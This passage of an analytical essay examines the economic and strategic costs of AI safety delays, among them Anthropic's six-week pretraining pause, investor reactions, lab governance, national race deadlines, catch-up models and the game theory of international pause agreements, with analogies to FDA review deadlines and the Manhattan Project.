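| Anthropic's pretraining, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, alignment | At least 1.1% | At least 12% |

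*Costs are shares of the postponed payoff at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The last column assumes that the loser gets nothing. They are calculations, not figures from the companies.*

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. The loss is smaller if competitors are delayed too, and one reader of the post pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn.

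Another reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have cost the company little. A third thought that employees would expose the pause if it were a sham. Anthropic also took steps that are hard to explain as routine. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

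Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Amodei wants a rule that would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. For a lab that discounts at 10 percent a year, the short wait lowers the present value of the postponed payoff by 0.4 percent and the long one by 1.6 to 2.4 percent. The difference matters much more when the lab has rivals, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone.

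### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, first reported the delay at 9:07 a.m. New York time, 23 minutes before the market opened. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent at the open. An opening price can reverse within hours, so it is a weaker measure of investors' reaction than the change over a full day or several days.

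Losing six weeks cannot explain a move this large. Anthropic had been considering a valuation of around $2 trillion in September, and 7 percent of that is $140 billion. Its annualised revenue was about $65 billion in July, or $7.5 billion every six weeks, and it kept earning this during the delay because its existing models stayed on sale. Unless the move was random, investors must have changed their minds about something that lasts much longer than the delay.

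Investors may have decided that the delay would make Anthropic safer. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 percent. But if investors had put that risk at 10 percent and fully priced it in, the delay would have had to remove about three quarters of it to offset the six weeks lost and still raise the shares by 7 percent. Very few people would expect that much from six weeks of work. A careful company might also avoid lawsuits, thefts and lost customers, which are more ordinary reasons for investors to welcome a delay.

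Investors may instead have expected competitors to slow down too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day and proposed shared safety standards, and Amodei asked in his essay for laws that would apply to every leading developer. If all the labs wait together, each loses only the present value that discounting removes from its delayed profits. Strict rules might even favour Anthropic, which has already paid for some of the safeguards that other labs would have to add.

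Nolan reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. On 1 December it announced that it had found a way to undo a type of encryption designed to resist even quantum computers, but saw no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, from the news digest Semblen. Investors who believed the rumour on Monday morning could have bought the shares as a bet on the company's technical lead, whatever they thought about the delay.

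The announcement on 30 November may have described the same delay as the prospectus. If so, investors had known about the delay since before the shares began trading, and they learned only its likely length, its wider purpose and the company's other measures. Amodei also stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. This matters because a product delay usually hurts a share price partly because it reveals problems at the company. A company can avoid some of that damage if it convinces investors that it chose to wait.

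The shares had been trading for only seven days, which is too short for a proper event study. Nobody could yet say how they normally moved relative to other technology shares. Suppose they typically rise or fall by 4 percent a day for unrelated reasons. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a six-week delay would lower their price by 1.1 percent, and nobody could distinguish that effect from chance using a single announcement. It would take the average of more than 50 such announcements, so the 101 firms studied by Hendricks and Singhal are better evidence than one day's price change.

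The morning shows that a lab can announce a safety delay without its shares collapsing. It doesn't show that the delay raised them, and an earlier episode points the other way. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, and AI-related shares around the world fell the following Monday. Randall links the fall to fears that a slowdown would spread through the sector. Many of those companies supply or use AI and would lose business if all the labs bought fewer chips, whereas a lab might gain from a slower race.

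Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted in September that investors would necessarily object to the labs' calls for restraint. He thought they would mind if the companies really stopped buying compute, training models and planning share offerings, but "that's not what they're saying". On his view, a calm share price may partly reflect investors' disbelief, and they could react much worse to a longer or more costly delay than to one of six weeks.

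### What pushes the labs to hurry

A week after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic was discussing whether to speed up the release of a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September. The new model would come out before Anthropic's share offering, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources. One source said the company was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision.

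Astra quickly took about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors began to question Anthropic's position. Others replied that large companies are slow to change suppliers, and many expected the lead to keep moving from one lab to another. If they are right, a lab that falls behind for one generation of models loses some sales but not the market, and a month's delay does much less damage than it would in a race for a permanent prize.

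A planned offering adds a deadline to this competition. A strong model can raise the price of every share sold if it launches just before the sale, but it can't increase the proceeds if it launches a month later. Anthropic could move the deadline and did so. It had earlier planned to begin marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest. This reason for haste ended with the offering. Ortutay reports that the sale raised $81 billion, the most ever for such an offering, and Amodei's November essay came too late to reduce that amount.

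Discounting also played a direct part. According to the Reuters report, rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive, and Anthropic was debating how to balance spending on new models against becoming more profitable. If the discount rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, a profit expected in five years loses almost 10 percent of its present value, while a six-week delay becomes only slightly more expensive. Higher rates therefore put far more pressure on a lab to show that its distant profits will come than to release a particular model six weeks earlier, though managers may respond by rushing anyway.

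A lab that slows down can also lose customers. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the companies' pledges had unsettled some start-ups that buy from them. A start-up that builds on Claude may be counting on a better version next year. If it doubts that the version will come, it can design its product to make switching suppliers easy, and it might leave long before a delay affects any model it uses today.

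The largest pressure may come from the labs' spending on data centres. Randall cites a report that Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments in the 11 months to August 2026, enough for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity. By the time of the offering, its committed infrastructure spending had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. The commitments equal about 20 years of sales at that rate, although sales have been growing very fast.

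Anthropic would still owe these bills if it paused training. If it paid the $900.9 billion evenly over ten years, about $10 billion would fall due in any six weeks. During a pause, the same chips could serve customers or run safety research, so the delay would cost only the difference in value between these uses and pretraining. But the commitments make a revenue shortfall dangerous. The $81 billion from the offering covers only 9 percent of them, so the company needs years of rapid growth or further investment. A lab that fears running out of money behaves like one with a much higher discount rate.

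It is hard to judge Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, accepts some of it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. Anthropic's six-week delay and its plan to answer Astra before the offering came within three months of each other.

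### Staying private and keeping control

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that the company would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made a listing "ill-advised". The postponement removed one deadline and meant that OpenAI would not have to explain each training pause to public shareholders. The company still had competitors, private investors and a need for money. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two training pauses, so it was still competing hard for customers while it held back the development of later models.

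Anthropic tried to raise money from a listing without letting shareholders set its pace. Its directors have to weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated public benefit, and the company warned in its prospectus that these duties could conflict with its financial performance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else.

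Public shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, but they cannot replace the directors or force the company to accept a takeover. This protects Anthropic mainly against the short time horizons that executives describe in surveys. Over a short horizon, a few weeks of delay look far more expensive than they are to an owner who counts all future profits. If the directors can safely ignore the current quarter's results, they can approve a useful delay much more easily.

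The arrangement does not protect Anthropic from rivals. If a competitor will match the new model in three months on average, and Anthropic would then keep half of the payoff, a six-week delay reduces its expected payoff by about 19 percent, whoever controls the votes. The company also still needs customers, and employees who own shares may leave if the price stays low for long. Investors who have no say may demand a higher return, which would raise the cost of capital and make every delay slightly more expensive.

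The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing the special vote, so personal wealth should influence their decisions less than their votes would suggest. Their joint control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The arrangement does not oblige the founders or the trustees to prefer caution. They could use the same votes to speed up development over shareholders' objections if they believed a delay would give the lead to someone more dangerous.

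## Perceived national deadlines

Governments also fear losing the lead to someone more dangerous, often by a particular date. A president may believe that a rival country will catch up within a year, or that the first country to build a certain system will stay ahead permanently. A perceived deadline like this can make a government refuse a month of testing, even though, at its official discount rates, a month's delay would reduce the present value of the technology's benefits by well under 1 percent.

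### How a deadline differs from a discount rate

Suppose a national programme has ten months of work left and expects a rival to win in twelve. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, two months of testing reduce the present value of the payoff by 1.7 percent. A third month moves the finish past the deadline, and the programme loses almost the whole payoff. The loss from each month of delay therefore depends on the slack, the time between the expected finish and the deadline.

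A deadline is therefore no argument against testing while the schedule has slack, but ordinary overruns also use up slack. If the programme usually runs a month late, it can safely spend only one month on tests. If it expects to finish in month 13 whatever it does, the deadline gives it no reason to hurry.

If nobody knows when the deadline will fall, the expected loss grows gradually with delay instead of arriving all at once. A deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment has a constant hazard rate, which adds to the discount rate just as the hazard from a rival does. If the average wait is a year, a month's delay again reduces expected value by 8.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent from discounting alone.

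Many beliefs lie between these cases. Suppose the government thinks the deadline will fall between month 9 and month 15, with every month in that range equally likely. A programme that finishes in month 10 has a five in six chance of being in time. One month of testing lowers this to four in six, which reduces the expected payoff by a fifth. The fourth month of testing halves the remaining expected payoff, and the fifth reduces it to zero.

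### How long the American lead is

For the United States, the perceived deadline usually comes from an estimate of its lead over China. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, President Trump said the country was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and did not say when the race would end. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

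Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, estimated in October 2026 that the lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety.

Most other estimates of the lead are between three and eight months. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months in its proposals for pacing, and at three to six in another analysis based on each country's supply of chips. The security company Recorded Future (2025) also estimated three to six months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

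Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model well below the frontier on cyber tasks, so the length of the lead depends on which ability is measured.

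The Chinese government also set a date in its 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials have been less definite about slowing down. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), but neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

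It is also uncertain whether China is running the race that American officials describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush to get there could provoke it into racing. The deadline could then become real because Americans believed in it, much as each state in Tan's model deploys because it expects the other to.

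### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, even though the lead is only four to eight months. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training models on the output of American models and from using algorithms that Americans discovered.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan expresses this as a formula. The follower's speed is

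speed = a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research advances at a steady rate, it draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is δG/a at the moment the leader stops, the ratio of copying to own research.

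Suppose the follower is 100 points, or six months, behind. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. When the gap has fallen to 50 points, copying adds only 6.6 points a month. Just before the follower draws level, it gains little more than the 3.4 points from its own research. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months instead of six.

Gan inferred this rate of copying from the AI Futures Project's two figures. With a six-month lead, about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from copying for the year to be right. The share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly. A rival that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months to close a six-month lead.

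The date can also move. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying would give a halted leader another 2.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would give the leader another 1.5 months. Time spent protecting models from theft can therefore regain part of the lead it uses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that without such protection the lead is largely illusory, because a rival could steal it overnight.

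### Whether a year is enough for safety work

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats the year as a strict limit, so no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The disaster hazard must also never exceed a ceiling of about 0.05 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling. Even if the labs devoted all their compute to safety research, they would need at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling.

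The two promises can be compatible because the 12-month limit applies to the delay, not the total time. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the labs have 30 months in all. The promises are certain to conflict only if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, because then even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough. A shorter lead leaves less room for error, and by the same formula the cut-off rises to 72 percent if the labs may be only six months late and to 86 percent if they may be only two months late.

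The labs also have to build the models in that time. Gan proposes that they spend up to a year on safety research alone and then follow the normal development path. Compute quadruples in a year, so the delayed labs can repeat that path with an eighth of their compute instead of half and put the rest into safety. The labs can keep both promises this way as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At that minimum, the chance of disaster is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the scenario's full-speed race. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

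If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months at the start would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent. But he fitted that productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and no experiment has measured it.

A foreign rival changes these results, because its models can also cause a disaster. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader stops for 12 months at the start to do safety research while the follower races on, the chance falls to 29 percent. This assumes the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the technology. If the danger from the follower continued until it had finished too, a pause by the leader would reduce the risk much less.

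For a country racing a rival, the timing of a safety delay matters as much as its length, and a late delay can increase the danger. A cap on the leader's monthly hazard slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when its models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, with equally powerful models but less safety knowledge, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 80 to 97 percent.

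### When both countries pause

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each must be able to detect cheating in time to respond. Gan finds that the time available to detect cheating and respond shrinks during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused level if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later.

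He builds a game on these numbers. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other country finds out in time and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance at 32 percent. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

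The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but it could never start if inspection cost twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact duration means little, but he notes that discounting would make the agreement harder to sustain. A country that cheats gains time immediately and faces the consequences only after the other country finds out, so an impatient government needs closer monitoring.

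Agreements are hardest between near equals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at Gan's original inspection cost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that can each pause or accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe by racing. The pressure to race is greatest when they are level. A state with a long lead is freer to pause, although its rival may then race to overtake it.

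Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is small. If the runner-up would still get 40 percent of the winner's prize, a state that misses the deadline loses 60 percent of the prize instead of nearly all of it. Once a state considers loss of control much worse than defeat, pausing can be in its own interest whatever its rival does.

### The effect of a near finish

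A deadline can also come from a belief about when the technology will arrive. According to Axios, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away.

The model by Han and colleagues shows why perceived deadlines matter. In each round of their race, developers can earn a benefit of 4, and careful ones pay a safety cost of 1. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize of 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters far more than the ordinary benefits. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the ordinary benefits matter far more. When developers who always skip safety face a 60 percent risk of disaster, they take over in short races, while careful developers take over in long ones.

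Han and colleagues find two thresholds for the risk of disaster in short races. Everyone is better off if all developers are careful when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of careless developers relative to careful ones. But careful behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone skips safety even though all would gain by being careful.

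Neither threshold contains a discount rate, so perfectly patient developers would face the same dilemma. A warning that powerful AI is close may therefore backfire, because it makes the danger seem more urgent but also makes the prize seem close enough to be worth racing for. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whichever strategy has earned more, so their result describes how habits spread among developers better than how one government decides.

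Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of this race on 338 people in 172 pairs. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and more money but raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race. The risk grew with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The experiment did not confirm the researchers' hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent behaved no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict unsafe moves. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, this means about a 65 percent chance of an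 unsafe move.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just moved safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by 34 percent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 27 percent in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is significant by the usual standard. But among players who had just made an unsafe move against a careful opponent, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

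The races also had no deadline, only a constant chance of ending, which works like a discount rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rivalry than about how people behave as a known date approaches.

### Drug reviews and the atomic bomb

Drug regulation offers evidence about safety when deadlines are known in advance. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, in return for fees from the companies that apply. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before these dates. Drugs approved in the final two months later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

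FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrected figures. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before the deadlines, and that those drugs had more withdrawals and serious safety warnings.

The bunching is good evidence that the deadlines affected when officials decided. It is harder to show that haste caused the later problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to reach the deadline anyway. Officials could also meet the FDA's deadlines by refusing a doubtful drug, whereas a government that believes it must deploy a technology before its rival cannot meet its deadline by deciding not to deploy.

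The Manhattan Project continued after the threat that had set its deadline disappeared. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb in August.

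New reasons for haste had replaced the old one. The war with Japan was still killing many people every month, so delay did harm even without a deadline. President Truman was also due to meet Stalin at Potsdam from 17 July, and the project's leaders wanted a result before the talks. They tested the bomb on 16 July, although their chief meteorologist had preferred dates later that week and overnight storms had threatened to bring fallout down in the rain.

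Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. If the comparison with the Manhattan Project holds, evidence that China is further behind than expected might do little to slow such a programme. Trump's stated aim in September was to stay ahead, which has no end date.

### Leaders' terms in office

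A leader's time in office can also set a deadline. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 25 months after December 2026. Suppose that in December 2026 a new AI system is 20 months from being ready, and that the president counts only the benefits that arrive before the term ends. A one-month delay then removes one of the five months of benefits, or 20 percent of what the president counts. If the country also counts the benefits after the term and discounts them all at 7 percent a year, the same delay reduces their value by 0.6 percent.

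If the system would be ready only after 30 months, this president would not mind the delay at all. A short horizon therefore leads to haste only when the system can just be finished in time. This president would also give no weight to a disaster after 2029. The short horizon weakens the case for testing in both examples, because much of the harm that testing prevents would occur under a later president.

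A leader who might lose power at any time is more like someone with a high discount rate. If the leader expects four more years in office, the risk of losing power adds 25 percentage points to the yearly rate, and a month's delay then reduces the payoff by about 2 percent more. That is a large effect compared with official rates, but much smaller than that of a rival expected in a year.

Elections can also reward delay. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major election issue in 2026, with voters in both parties worried about the land, water and electricity that data centres use. Politicians may therefore prefer to slow down. China abolished term limits for its president in 2018, so its leaders may have longer time horizons, but that alone doesn't show they are more patient about AI.

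### Weeks of delay and months of lead

The estimates do not support treating a delay of a few weeks as too damaging, although officials who want to keep the lead sometimes see any slowdown that way. The table shows how likely a complete halt is to use up the whole lead under three beliefs about when a rival will catch up, each with an average of 12 months.

| Length of the halt | Exactly 12 months | Anywhere from 6 to 18 months | At any moment, 12 months on average |
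|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Three months | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Six months | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Nine months | 0% | 25% | 53% |
| Thirteen months | 100% | 58% | 66% |

*Chance that the rival draws level before the halt ends. In the middle column, every date in the range is equally likely.*

A six-week safety delay has a large downside only if the lead could vanish at any moment. A rival's research doesn't usually end a lead that suddenly, since it takes time and leaves traces in the models the rival releases. A finished model could be stolen on any day, but developers can use some of the delay to improve security.

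A short halt also does less lasting damage to a lead than its length suggests. In Gan's formula, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a six-week halt closes 23 percent of the gap. When the leader resumes its old speed, the follower has less to copy and falls behind again. The leader regains about half of its lost lead within five months.

A country that loses its lead may still finish first. In Gan's main example, the leader could stop for three years, be overtaken, and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to copy and slows to about 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage at the same level. This result depends heavily on his estimate of copying, and a country might suffer attacks during the year or two it was behind.

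Parrack thinks a leading American lab could recover from a short delay even without copying, because it has more compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor. He estimates that this lets the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, a lab that had fallen a month behind would need just over a month to catch up. The AI Futures Project points out that China could narrow this advantage by concentrating its chips in a single project.

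Haste has also slowed American labs. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. If steadier work would have avoided some of those setbacks, it would have made up for part of a safety delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a related argument about regulation, estimating that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent.

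The fear of a few weeks' delay is much more reasonable near the end of a close race. If two countries were both within a month of a system that would give its owner lasting control, one that spent six weeks on testing could permanently lose the race, and neither a large supply of chips nor a low discount rate would help. A government that expects to reach that point can do more of its testing and security work earlier, while its lead is still large enough.
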